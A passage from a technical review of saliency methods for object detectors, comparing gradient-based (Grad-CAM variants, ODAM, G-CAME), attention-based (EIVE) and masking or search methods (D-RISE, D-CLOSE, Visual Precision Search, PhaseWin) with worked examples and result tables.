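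Gwon and Howell checked the edge maps by cutting each labelled object into thirds and measuring how much of each edge's map fell in the third nearest that edge. They report substantial overlap. The test assumes that the evidence for an edge lies near that edge, so it measures plausibility.

Layer-wise relevance propagation is harder to transfer because its rules depend on the architecture. *Contrastive Relevance Propagation for Interpreting Predictions by a Single-Shot Object Detector* (Tsunakawa, Kameya and colleagues, 2019) adapts it to SSD with rules specific to that detector. For classifiers, contrastive versions compare relevance for the predicted class with relevance for other classes, so that evidence shared by all of them counts less. *BSED* (2023) describes a later version for YOLO that limits the calculation to the target object.

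Padmanabhan and colleagues describe the SSD method as explaining class and box decisions separately, but Gwon and Howell say that the versions for SSD and YOLOv5 explain only the class. A plain gradient is a safer choice for maps of box edges because it works for any output that the software can differentiate.

### Why Grad-CAM highlights every person

Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, the average of its gradient over the whole grid. Suppose the grid has just two cells, one for each person in the street photo, and a channel that responds to people has an activation of 2 in both. The target is the "person" score of the left-hand detection, which depends on the channel only at the left-hand person, so the gradient is 0.4 there and 0 at the other.

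| | Left-hand person | Right-hand person |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient of the left-hand score | 0.4 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM: average gradient (0.2) × activation | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gradient × activation at each position | 0.8 | 0 |

The gradient was already enough to locate the right person, but averaging discarded that information, so the map highlighted every place the channel was active. Averaging does little harm for a classifier, because its "person" score applies to the whole photo.

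*Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) uses Grad-CAM to explain YOLOv2's detection of the right-most of three boats in a photo, and the resulting map highlights all three. The paper's remedy, DetGrad-CAM, does not average over positions. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, nevertheless describe this work as category-specific and present their own method as the first to explain single detections using the network's internals. Gwon and Howell classify DetGrad-CAM's maps as localised, which better fits the 2019 paper's own description. FullGrad-CAM, from *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023), also drops the averaging.

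A map of the right object can still mislead if the software scales it poorly. *Explaining YOLO* (2022) applied Grad-CAM to single YOLO detections and found that normalisation greatly affects how people read the result. If the maps for two detected people peak at 0.8 and 0.08, scaling each map to its own maximum makes them look equally strong. Scaling both to 0.8 makes the weaker one nearly invisible.

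### Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM

Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM keeps Grad-CAM's averaged weight $\alpha_k$ and adds a second factor that restores the position. Let $Y$ be the class score of one detection and $g^k_{ij}$ its gradient with respect to channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$. The map is

$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\,\frac{|g^k_{ij}|}{\max_{p,q}|g^k_{pq}|}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}$$

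In the example, the extra factor is 1 at the left-hand person and 0 at the right-hand one, so the map becomes (0.4, 0).

The factor uses absolute values, so it loses the sign of the gradient at each position. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 at both the face and the foot of one person, with gradients of 0.6 and −0.2. The average gradient is 0.2, and the map's values are 0.2 at the face and about 0.07 at the foot, even though more activation at the foot would lower the score. Multiplying each activation by the gradient at the same position gives 0.6 at the face and −0.2 at the foot.

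Yamauchi (2024), in *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++*, addresses a different weakness. An averaged weight depends on how much of the grid a feature covers, so maps often show only part of an object, such as the area around a teddy bear's nose. The successor borrows the weighted sum of positive gradients from Grad-CAM++ and restricts it to the detection:

$$a^k_{ij} = \frac{g^{(2)}_{kij}}{2g^{(2)}_{kij}\,m_{ij} + \sum_{p,q}A^k_{pq}\,m_{pq}\,g^{(3)}_{kij}}$$

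The mask $m$ is 1 in the region from which the detector computed the score and 0 elsewhere. If a channel has 12 active cells on one person and 3 on a smaller one, and the two regions do not overlap, the mask reduces the number of active cells in the smaller person's sum from 15 to 3.

Yamauchi compared six methods on Faster R-CNN, using COCO photos. The deletion and insertion scores in the table are based on the class probability. D-RISE, the masking method by Petsiuk and colleagues, used 1,000 masks.

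| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game | Saliency inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.201 | 0.650 | 39% | 13% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.104 | 0.853 | 65% | 15% |
| D-RISE | 0.154 | 0.781 | 62% | 12% |
| ODAM | 0.113 | 0.745 | 92% | 74% |
| Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM | 0.071 | 0.916 | 91% | 73% |
| Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++ | 0.055 | 0.942 | 98% | 74% |

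Grad-CAM++, which cannot distinguish between two people, beat ODAM on both deletion and insertion. A map can evidently score well on those tests with only 15% of its saliency in the right box, perhaps because a broad map restores the whole object and its surroundings early. The study covers one detector, and its author proposed the two methods at the bottom of the table. *Spatial Sensitive Grad CAM*, a code page for those methods, lists a later and longer paper, from 2025, on the original version.

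### ODAM

ODAM multiplies gradient and activation position by position, after smoothing the gradient:

$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Phi(g^k)_{ij}\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is a Gaussian blur whose size depends on the size of the detected object. Without it, the speckle of raw gradients would carry over into the map. The blur also spreads a little saliency into neighbouring cells. If it moves a tenth of the gradient in the example to the neighbouring cell, the map changes from (0.8, 0) to (0.72, 0.08).

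The target can be any output with a gradient, so ODAM also makes maps for box edges. Zhao and Chan mostly used FCOS, a one-stage detector that predicts how far each edge lies from a grid point. For these distances, a positive gradient means that a feature moves the predicted edge outwards, and the ReLU keeps only such features. Maps for the class score tended to highlight the middle of an object, while maps for the edges tended to highlight its outer parts. In one photo, the detector placed the right edge of a surfboard too far out, and the map for that edge highlighted a person's leg.

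Showing only outward pushes in the edge maps is a design choice. Zhao and Chan asked ten people to rank four ways of drawing the maps, and this one had the best average rank, 2.06 out of 4. A signed version, which shows pushes in both directions, came second with 2.39. Although people preferred the simpler picture, the inward pushes are still relevant evidence, and an engineer investigating a box that is too small should look at them.

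Zhao and Chan report that ODAM takes about 2 milliseconds per detection, compared with about three minutes per image for D-RISE with 5,000 masks. These times are not directly comparable, because D-RISE can reuse its masked photos for every detection in an image. Xiang and colleagues timed ODAM on transformer detectors at 0.17 to 0.25 seconds per object on COCO, at least 100 times faster than D-RISE with 2,000 masks. On Cityscapes, a dataset of crowded street scenes, ODAM was only about 15 to 30 times faster, because D-RISE could share its masked photos among more objects.

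For their main comparison, Zhao and Chan explained objects in COCO that FCOS had located with an IoU above 0.9:

| Measure | Grad-CAM | D-RISE | ODAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 92.8 | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 36.8 | 43.4 | 50.3 |
| Pointing game | 26.7% | 82.6% | 91.9% |
| Saliency inside the box | 20.7% | 17.4% | 73.1% |
| Share of on-object saliency that falls in other objects' boxes | 77.0% | 71.0% | 34.8% |

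ODAM scores only very slightly better than D-RISE on deletion. It scores much better on the share of saliency inside the box, but D-RISE maps, like those of RISE, have a nonzero background, which lowers that score regardless of what the map highlights.

The clearest evidence that ODAM separates neighbouring objects is a user study. Participants saw a saliency map for a photo of a crowd and drew a box around the person they thought the detector had found. They were right 94% of the time with ODAM, 61% with D-RISE and 14% with Grad-CAM. Unlike asking people which map looks better, this task has a correct answer, but it tests only whether the map shows which object the detector found, not why the detector found it.

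These results are hard to reconcile with Yamauchi's. In the FCOS test, Grad-CAM++ had a deletion score of 92.5, far worse than ODAM's. The difference between FCOS and Faster R-CNN cannot fully explain the conflict, because Zhao and Chan also tested Faster R-CNN, on PASCAL VOC, and ODAM again won clearly, with an insertion score of 58.0 to 22.4. The layer, the fill and the selection of detections are other possible causes. Each paper's own method did best in its own test, so a user choosing between ODAM and Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++ should compare both on their own detector.

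Zhao and Chan also trained detectors to produce maps that separate objects better. They added a training loss that favours similar maps for boxes on the same object and different maps for boxes on different objects. Less saliency spread to neighbouring objects, but the insertion score fell from 50.3 to 46.7. They acknowledge a trade-off, since a map confined to one object cannot show that the detector used context.

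They then used these maps in non-maximum suppression. Two overlapping boxes both survive if their maps have little in common, which would keep the box around the right-hand person in the street photo. On crowd photos, FCOS found 75.1% of the heavily overlapped people, up from 61.6%. Without the extra training, the same thresholds let through more false alarms. So the maps contain usable information about which object is which, but part of it had to be trained into the detector.

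### A Gaussian mask around the object

*G-CAME* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses the last convolutional layer before the class scores in YOLOX, a one-stage detector. The final step is a 1 by 1 convolution, so each score depends on a single grid cell of that layer and its gradient is zero everywhere else. Multiplying the activations by the gradient position by position would therefore produce a map with one bright square.

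G-CAME uses this cell only to locate the object. It calculates one weight per channel, as Grad-CAM does, and multiplies the weighted activations by a Gaussian centred on the cell $(i_t, j_t)$:

$$G_{ij} = \exp\Big(-\frac{(i-i_t)^2 + (j-j_t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The width $\sigma$ depends on the average gradient and on how much the grid shrinks the photo, but not directly on the size of the box. The formula treats channels with positive and negative weights separately and subtracts the second group from the first. Taken literally, this subtracts numbers that are already negative, which would turn evidence against the class into evidence for it, so it is worth checking how the code handles the sign.

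Each map takes about half a second to produce. On COCO, 67% of the saliency fell inside the labelled box, compared with 18% for D-RISE. For objects covering at most 0.5% of the image, the shares were 26% and 0.9%. D-RISE also gave nearly identical maps for two small traffic lights side by side.

Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad list as one of G-CAME's strengths that nearby objects don't interfere with its maps. The Gaussian mask guarantees this regardless of what the detector used. If YOLOX found the left-hand person partly because of the bicycle, the mask would fade the bicycle out, and the map would score better for hiding it. ODAM can show distant evidence if the user picks a layer early enough for the gradient to reach it. G-CAME can show which object a detection refers to, but not whether the detector relies on context.

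### Does a contribution to a coordinate need a baseline?

Unlike a probability, a box coordinate has no natural zero. The left edge of a box is "at 300" only because counting starts at the border of the photo. Cui and Fan argue that a contribution to a coordinate has no clear meaning until the user states a reference input and the detector's output for it. Their usual reference is a black image, for which DETR still returns boxes and scores.

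Suppose a DETR query puts the left edge of the left-hand person at x = 300 in the street photo and at x = 480 for a black image. The contributions should then add up to 300 − 480 = −180. Someone who measured from the image border instead would wrongly expect a total of +300.

Their method applies Integrated Gradients to a feature layer. Let $A$ be the features of the photo, $A'$ those of the black image, and $f$ the rest of the network from that layer to the chosen output. Then

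$$M_{ij} = \sum_k \big(A^k_{ij} - A'^k_{ij}\big)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big(A' + \tfrac{s}{n}(A - A')\Big)$$

Without its smoothing and ReLU, ODAM is the special case with one step ($n = 1$) and all-zero features as the reference. There may be no image that produces such features, so ODAM has no clear reference image.

Cui and Fan compared the methods on 1,194 COCO images. They measured the attribution error, which is the difference between a map's total and the change in output it should explain. Their own method used 256 steps, or 2,000 where the error stayed large.

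| Output or cost | ODAM | Cui and Fan, backbone features | Cui and Fan, encoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, class probability | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Error, left edge | 344.9 | 95.9 | 29.3 |
| Error, right edge | 176.7 | 98.7 | 30.1 |
| Error, bottom edge | 341.4 | 48.7 | 15.0 |
| Runtime, class probability | 3 min | 169 min | 36 min |
| Runtime, left edge | 3 min | 237 min | 78 min |

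An error of 0.98 is almost the full range of a probability, so the values in an ODAM map don't measure how much a region changed the output, such as adding 0.3 to the score or moving an edge by 40 pixels.

Cui and Fan take the objection too far, however. They treat a small attribution error as enough to call a method effective, but the error measures only whether the attributions add up to the correct total. A map that assigned the entire −180 to the top-left pixel would have an error of zero, even though people look at a heatmap to see how the attribution is distributed. Integrated Gradients also guarantees the correct total by design, given enough steps, so it was certain to do better on this measure. Cui and Fan themselves note that the two methods have different baselines and that comparing their errors is not strictly appropriate.

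The gradient shows directly which small changes would move the box's left edge, so that question needs no baseline. ODAM also uses the gradient but multiplies it by the activation, so its baseline is zero activation.

The encoder column also needs careful reading because DETR's encoder has already mixed information between positions, so the feature at a cat's paw may contain evidence from its head. Moving closer to the output reduces the error, but each grid cell then corresponds less closely to the pixels beneath it.

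Cui and Fan also reject ODAM's reversed sign for the right and bottom edges of a DETR box. The reversal gives the sign the same meaning for opposite edges, since a larger $x_{\min}$ makes a box smaller and a larger $x_{\max}$ makes it bigger. But the ReLU then deletes all the evidence with the opposite sign. When Cui and Fan kept the signs, they found that the bottom edge of a cat's box depended on the upper part of its feet as well as the tips of its paws. That example weakens the idea that a detector locates each edge from the nearest part of the object's outline, though it is a single photo.

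Cui and Fan's method must track the same output from the black image to the photo. DETR's queries provide a fixed output, but the final list of detections from FCOS or Faster R-CNN does not, and Cui and Fan have not yet applied the method to either model. For FCOS, they suggest using the fixed predictions it makes at each position. For now, the method suits someone who has a DETR-type model and a specific reference image in mind, and who can wait for the result.

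### Attention in transformer detectors

Detectors in the DETR family already compute attention weights that link each detection to parts of the image. In the encoder, image positions attend to one another. In the decoder, queries attend to one another and, through cross-attention, to the encoded image. Reading off one set of these weights gives a saliency map without extra computation.

Zhao and Chan examined attention maps for DETR. At a remote control lying on a bed, encoder attention spread to the surroundings, while ODAM's map for the class showed less context. Decoder attention highlighted a zebra's extremities on all sides, so it could not show which part mattered for the right edge of the box alone. They conclude that attention marks regions the detector may not use for its output. This is right in principle, but ODAM's map doesn't prove it here, because a local gradient can also miss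 context. Covering the bed and checking whether the output changed would have tested it directly.

GAE, the gradient-weighted attention method described earlier for classifiers, traces relevance from the query back through the cross-attention and the encoder. If a query attends to the encoded position of a person's hand, and that position drew half its content from the bicycle, GAE assigns part of the relevance to the bicycle.

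Cui and Fan quote later work by Zhao and Chan that presents maps for single coordinates as an advantage of ODAM over GAE. Cui and Fan show that GAE can also explain a coordinate, by starting from that output. They also object that ODAM's experiments used a simplified demonstration version of DETR and took features from the convolutional backbone, before the transformer processed them. In their examples with standard DETR, GAE's class maps fit the objects better than ODAM's. This is a judgement by eye on a few photos, so it establishes that GAE is a serious alternative but not that it is more faithful.

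### EIVE

EIVE, the 2026 method by Xiang and colleagues, uses only the cross-attention and needs no gradients. The user specifies a target class and a target box. EIVE then scores every query in the last decoder layer by

$$\phi = P(\text{target class}) \times \mathrm{IoU}(\text{query's box},\ \text{target box})$$

and picks the highest. It follows that query through all six decoder layers and turns the attention weights in each layer into a map $M_l$. Some detectors, such as Deformable DETR, attend only to a few sampled points at several scales. For these, EIVE places each weight at its sampled point, enlarges the maps to the size of the photo and averages them.

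The layers often disagree, so EIVE combines two kinds of average, with layer weights $w_l$ proportional to the query's $\phi$ in each layer:

$$M = \sqrt{\Big(\sum_l w_l M_l\Big)\odot \exp\Big(\sum_l w_l \log M_l\Big)}$$

For example, with two equally weighted layers, the person might score 0.3 in both, while a patch of background scores 0.64 in one and 0.01 in the other. An ordinary average ranks the background higher, at 0.325 to 0.3. The background's geometric average, the second factor in the formula, is only 0.08, which brings its combined score down to 0.16, below the person's 0.3.

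Xiang and colleagues tested five detectors on COCO and explained only correct detections. They compared methods including D-RISE, run with 2,000 masks, and VPS, which searches for a small set of image regions that is enough to produce the detection. The table covers three of the five detectors.

| Detector | Method | Class insertion (higher is better) | Class deletion (lower is better) | Pointing game | Seconds per object |
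|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | ODAM | 0.178 | 0.768 | 60% | 0.17 |
| | D-RISE | 0.177 | 0.773 | 59% | 18 |
| | VPS | 0.238 | 0.796 | 28% | 63 |
| | EIVE | 0.229 | 0.730 | 85% | 0.04 |
| Deformable DETR | ODAM | 0.273 | 0.332 | 75% | 0.23 |
| | D-RISE | 0.270 | 0.320 | 69% | 42 |
| | VPS | 0.310 | 0.314 | 33% | 111 |
| | EIVE | 0.387 | 0.321 | 100% | 0.08 |
| DINO | ODAM | 0.278 | 0.325 | 82% | 0.25 |
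| | D-RISE | 0.246 | 0.319 | 72% | 56 |
| | VPS | 0.281 | 0.317 | 35% | 118 |
| | EIVE | 0.318 | 0.322 | 73% | 0.08 |

EIVE was the fastest everywhere and had the best insertion score on all five detectors when the test tracked the box's IoU instead of the class. But it lost on class deletion for every detector except DETR, and VPS beat it on class insertion for DETR and DAB-DETR. On DINO, ODAM's brightest point hit the object more often than EIVE's. Many of the differences in deletion scores are too small to matter. For example, the scores of the four methods in the table are within 0.01 of one another on DINO.

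Xiang and colleagues suggest that masking and search methods do well on deletion because they mark broader regions, so the test removes context along with the object. If so, EIVE's compact maps leave out evidence that the detector can still use after the marked region is deleted, and they are better at showing what is enough for a detection than at showing everything it depends on.

The comparison omits GAE, the closest competing method, and runs ODAM on backbone features, a choice that Cui and Fan criticise. On Deformable DETR, the ordinary average put 74% of its saliency inside the box and the geometric average put 81% there. The combination reached 92%, which is odd because each of its values lies between the corresponding values of the two averages. The final rescaling, which sets the lowest value to zero, may account for part of the increase.

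EIVE is fast because it uses no gradients and, unlike GAE, does not trace the encoded features back through the encoder. The class and the box help to choose the query and weight the layers, but no gradient connects the attention to either output. EIVE therefore produces only one map per detection, which cannot show why the box's left edge lies where it does. Cross-attention is part of the detector's own computation, which Xiang and colleagues argue makes it faithful, but a query can attend strongly to a position whose content barely changes the output.

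Xiang and colleagues also trained detectors with a penalty on attention far from the labelled box. With images resized to 800 pixels, Deformable DETR's average precision, the standard measure of detection accuracy, rose from 0.382 to 0.396, and the share of saliency inside the box rose from 79% to 94%. The accuracy gain is useful, but the more concentrated maps are harder to interpret. The penalty trained the attention to stay near the box, and the detector's encoder can still pass on information about the bicycle that doesn't show up in the cross-attention.

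## How are masking and search methods carried over to detectors?

Masking methods need only a detector's output, so they also work on detectors available only as an online service. But the detector returns a new list of boxes for every masked photo, and the method has to reduce that list to one number that measures how much of the original detection is left.

### D-RISE step by step

D-RISE (Petsiuk et al.) keeps the random masks of RISE but weights them differently. It usually uses 5,000 masks, each drawn on a 16 by 16 grid in which each cell is visible with probability 0.5.

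D-RISE writes each detection as a vector $d = [L, O, P]$, where $L$ holds the corners of the box, $O$ is the objectness score and $P$ lists the class probabilities. In the target vector $d_t$, which stands for the detection to be explained, the objectness and the probability of the chosen class are 1, and all other class probabilities are 0. The detector runs on every masked photo, and D-RISE compares each candidate $d_j$ with the target:

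$$s(d_t, d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

The product is high only if the candidate has the right place, the right class and a high objectness. For detectors without an objectness score, D-RISE leaves out the last factor. The weight $w_i$ of mask $M_i$ is the score of the best match, and the map $H$ is the weighted sum of the masks:

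$$w_i = \max_j\, s(d_t, d_j), \qquad H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i M_i$$

Suppose one mask leaves the left-hand person in the street photo visible. The best candidate has an IoU of 0.8 with the original box, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.7, so the mask gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504. Another mask hides the person's head, and its best candidate gives it a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. Over thousands of masks, the head ends up with more weight than the road because masks that show the head tend to have higher weights.

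Taking the best match can also assign saliency to the wrong person. If the mask that hides the head leaves the right-hand person in full view, the detector may find that person with a class similarity of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.9. Their box has an IoU of one third with the target, so it scores 0.285, which exceeds the 0.12. The right-hand person's pixels then gain saliency for a detection of someone else. This may be one reason people in the crowd study by Zhao and Chan often picked the wrong person from a D-RISE map.

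The class factor also has a weakness because it compares only the proportions of the class scores. A candidate with a score of 0.05 for "person" and 0 for everything else has a class similarity of 1, the same as a candidate with 0.95. The objectness factor normally corrects for this, but some detectors score each class independently and have no objectness score.

With 5,000 masks on a V100 GPU, D-RISE took about 70 seconds to explain all of YOLOv3's detections in an image and 170 seconds to explain all of Faster R-CNN's.

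### How D-RISE did in its own tests

Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE with plain gradients and Grad-CAM on every detection that YOLOv3 made in the COCO validation photos.

| Method | Pointing game, box | Pointing game, outline | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.730 | 0.520 | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.523 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.405 |
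| D-RISE | 0.966 | 0.846 | 0.044 | 0.562 |

D-RISE was compared with two weak baselines, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient. Both explained only the class probability, and at the last layer of YOLOv3, Grad-CAM just displays a single output channel, which responds to every similar object. D-RISE and the plain gradient have almost equal deletion scores. D-RISE clearly leads on insertion, but that test measures the same similarity score that D-RISE uses to build its maps.

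The experiment with planted dots doesn't have this problem. When the team moved the blue dot away from the fire hydrant, the biased detector sometimes reported a hydrant in the background, and the map highlighted the dot. In a photo with a yellow dot, the map for a real stop sign didn't highlight the dot, but the map for a false detection on a blue sign below it did. A dot inside a hydrant's box also made the predicted box narrower. These results come from single photos, so they don't show how often D-RISE finds the dot.

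One example shows how hard it can be to interpret a saliency map. The biased detector labelled a hydrant as a bottle. The main text attributes the error to the hydrant's top, which looks like a bottle's, while the figure's caption attributes it to the dot. Running the detector again with the dot removed would show which explanation is right.

The team also cropped and aligned the maps for all detections of a class and averaged them. For the biased detector, the average hydrant map had a bright spot at the top left corner, where the dots had been during training, and an engineer who knew nothing about the dots could have noticed it. On ordinary COCO photos, the average map for "sink" was bright above the box, and the team realised that the annotators had left the tap out of the sink's box. Averaging can reveal a cue that the detector regularly uses but that would be hard to recognise in one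 noisy map, but only if the cue keeps the same position relative to the object.

In the user study comparing maps from a strong and a weak YOLOv3, more than a fifth of the judgements favoured neither map, even though the detectors differed widely in average precision on COCO (55.3% and 33.1%). D-RISE also passed a weight randomisation test, in which its maps became unintelligible, though the paper gives no measure of the change.

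### Explaining an object that the detector missed

D-RISE can also explain an object that the detector missed if the user supplies the object's true box and class as the target vector.

Petsiuk and colleagues made a saliency map for a backpack that the detector had missed, and the map highlighted its straps. They suggest that the detector recognised useful features but discarded the object at a later step, such as non-maximum suppression. If the map highlights nothing relevant, the detector has probably not learned the features.

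That reading depends on the size of the mask weights as well as the pattern in the map. Software usually rescales each map to fill the colour range, so a map whose weights never exceed 0.02 can look as convincing as one whose weights reach 0.6. The user should check the highest weight first. If it is close to zero, no masked image produced a detection similar to the missing one, and the bright areas may be mostly due to chance.

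When a detector misclassifies an object or places its box badly, D-RISE can make one map for the true detection and another for the predicted one, then subtract them. In one photo, the difference showed that an umbrella's handle had stretched the predicted box. In another, the surroundings of a television seemed to have led the detector to classify it as a microwave.

### Masks that follow the image

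In *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection*, Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue that D-RISE, which builds its masks from a grid of square cells, works best for rectangular objects and needs its settings tuned to each object's size. Their method, D-CLOSE, divides the photo into segments of similar colour at five levels of detail, from 150 segments to 2,400. It uses 800 masks per level, or 4,000 in all.

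D-CLOSE also corrects for chance differences in how often each pixel is visible. In the example above, the person's torso is visible under both masks and the head under only one. A plain sum therefore scores the torso higher (0.504 + 0.12 = 0.624) than the head (0.504), even though hiding the head damaged the detection. D-CLOSE divides each pixel's total by the number of masks that show it, which gives the torso 0.312 and the head 0.504. With thousands of masks the counts are nearly equal, so the correction matters most when there are few.

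It then merges the five maps $S_1$ to $S_5$, from coarse to fine:

$$A_1 = (S_1 + S_2)\,S_2, \qquad A_k = (A_{k-1} + S_{k+1})\,S_{k+1} \quad \text{for } k = 2, 3, 4$$

A pixel with a value of 0.5 at every level ends with 0.5, while one with 0.9 at every level ends with about 3.4, so the merging stretches a ratio of 1.8 to almost 7. In the team's own breakdown, merging raised the share of saliency inside the box from 13% to 35%, but raised the insertion score minus the deletion score only from 87.4 to 88.1. Much of the improvement in focus probably comes from higher contrast.

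Truong and colleagues report that D-CLOSE beat D-RISE on COCO with the detector YOLOX. They also used D-CLOSE to examine the detector's mistakes. When YOLOX mislabeled a bed as a couch, the map highlighted the surroundings, and when it drew too small a box around a dining table, the map covered the tabletop but not the legs.

SODEx takes a simpler approach, wrapping the detector in a stand-in classifier that outputs one score for the chosen object and then running LIME on that score. The review by Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad also covers BODEM and GSM-HM, which mask large cells first and then examine the promising areas with smaller ones. This takes fewer masks, but the first round could miss evidence that shows up only in small pieces. BODEM is meant for cases where the user sees only box coordinates, with no class scores or confidence.

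Andres and colleagues tested segment-based masks on two robotics tasks with YOLOv8. Their version, D-MFPP, uses segments of several sizes and the D-RISE similarity score. The standard YOLOv8 software reports only the top class of each box, so they reduced the score to IoU times confidence. Without a class term, changing a box's label from "human" to "gripper" would not lower its score. The maps therefore explain why the detector found something there rather than why it chose the class.

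The table gives their D-Deletion scores, where lower is better. A detection counts only if it keeps its class and stays near the original box.

| Number of masks | Robot workspace: D-RISE | Robot workspace: D-MFPP | Battery assembly: D-RISE | Battery assembly: D-MFPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.070 | 0.051 | 0.078 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| 5,000 | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
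| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.041 |

Segments seem to help when there is time for only a few hundred masks, but the grid does about as well with more masks. However, the team had only 18 test photos for the workspace and seven photos in total for the batteries. D-MFPP's score in the workspace got worse between 500 and 1,000 masks, which suggests that chance has a considerable effect on these scores.

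The battery photos give clearer evidence for matching each detection. They contain several identical batteries, and the brightest point of a D-RISE map always fell on the right one. With RISE, which follows only the class, this happened for 1.4% of the batteries, and with LIME for 32%. A sliding patch of 32 or 64 pixels gave no explanation for people, probably because it never hid enough of a person in the 1,280-pixel-wide photos to change the detection.

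### Regions that matter together

A random-mask average gives each region its own value, but a region's effect can depend on which other regions are visible. Suppose the similarity score for the bicycle is 0.9 with both wheels visible, 0.2 with one and 0 with neither. Covering either wheel alone lowers the score by 0.7, so covering them separately credits the wheels with 1.4 in total, more than the full score of 0.9. Shapley values average what each wheel adds over both orders of revealing them. The first wheel revealed adds 0.2 and the second adds 0.7, so each wheel gets 0.45 and the total is 0.9.

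Computing Shapley values requires many runs of the detector. FSOD, as Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad describe it, moves that work into training. It trains a second network to predict the Shapley values from the detector's features, the class and a map of the target object's location. During training, random masks are used to check whether the predictions fit the detector's behaviour. Afterwards, the second network produces a saliency map in real time, without masks. However, FSOD needs access to the detector's internal features, and on an unusual photo, the second network could make errors as well as the detector.

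Even exact Shapley values cannot show that the two wheels depend on each other, because two independent wheels could also get 0.45 each. Other methods search for sets of regions directly. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes VX-CODE as combining Shapley values with a step-by-step search for important patches. The paper's own method relies on search alone.

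### Visual Precision Search

Chen and colleagues wanted to explain detectors that take a text prompt. Grounding DINO finds objects that match a word or phrase, and Florence-2 is a multimodal language model that outputs box coordinates as text.

Visual Precision Search divides the photo into about 100 segments. Let $G(S)$ be the best match for the target when only the segments in $S$ are visible, with $b_t$ as the target box, $b_j$ as a candidate box and $p_j$ as its confidence in the target class:

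$$G(S) = \max_j\; \mathrm{IoU}(b_t, b_j)\cdot p_j$$

A good set of segments should restore the detection when nothing else is visible and destroy it when removed from the photo. With $V$ as the set of all segments, the objective adds the two:

$$F(S) = G(S) + \big(1 - G(V\setminus S)\big)$$

The search is greedy. It begins with an empty set, tries adding each remaining segment, keeps the one that gives the highest $F$, and repeats until it has ranked them all. The table shows the search for the left-hand person in a photo with only three segments.

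| Visible segments $S$ | $G(S)$ | $G$ of the rest | $F(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| Head | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| Torso | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.7 |
| Road | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| Head and torso | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Head and road | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.3 |
| All three | 0.90 | 0 | 1.9 |

The search picks the head, then the torso and finally the road. To colour the map, it gives the first segment a value of 0 and lowers each later value by the change in $F$ at that step. The torso gets −0.7 and the road −0.8. After the software rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, these values become about 0.13 and 0. The torso therefore looks almost as unimportant as the road, although it raised $F$ by 0.7. Because a large increase in $F$ lowers a segment's value, the user should trust the order of the segments and not their brightness.

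Ranking $m$ segments takes $m(m+1)/2$ trials, and each trial runs the detector twice, once with the chosen segments and once with the rest. That comes to 2,550 runs for 50 segments and 10,100 for 100. The search must also be repeated for every object, whereas D-RISE can reuse its masked photos.

Chen and colleagues justify the greedy search with a classic theorem. If adding a segment never lowers the objective, and each segment adds less the more segments are already there, the greedy result for a given number of segments is at least 63% as good as the best possible. But *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that $F$ can meet both conditions only in the trivial case where every segment adds a fixed amount regardless of the others.

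The reason is that a segment adds the same amount to $F$ whether it comes first or last in the ranking. In the example, the torso adds 0.6 in both positions. If its contribution could never grow as more segments were added before it, it would have to be 0.6 in every position, but after the head it adds 0.7. The greedy search may still work well in practice, but without that guarantee.

### PhaseWin

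Most of those thousands of runs score segments that are unlikely to be picked next. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same objective but shortens the search.

PhaseWin scores all the remaining segments once and accepts the best as an anchor. It then sets two thresholds as fractions of the anchor's gain. For example, if the gain is 0.4 and the thresholds are 50% and 5% of it, segments that gained at least 0.2 go into a pool of strong candidates, those that gained 0.02 or less drop out, and the rest wait for the next phase. Within the pool, PhaseWin rescores only a small window of top candidates, such as 16 when the photo has 50 segments. It can also postpone a candidate to avoid a poor early choice. Once the gains become small compared with the latest accepted gain, the phase ends and PhaseWin scores all the remaining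 segments again.

On correct COCO detections with 50 segments, PhaseWin reached 92% of the greedy search's insertion score with 21% of the runs. The abstract gives a higher figure, over 95% with 20% of the runs. On Florence-2, PhaseWin saved only about 14% of the runs. Florence-2 gives no confidence scores, so the search can use only the IoU. Its segments also tend to matter in combination, so early scores don't predict later ones well.

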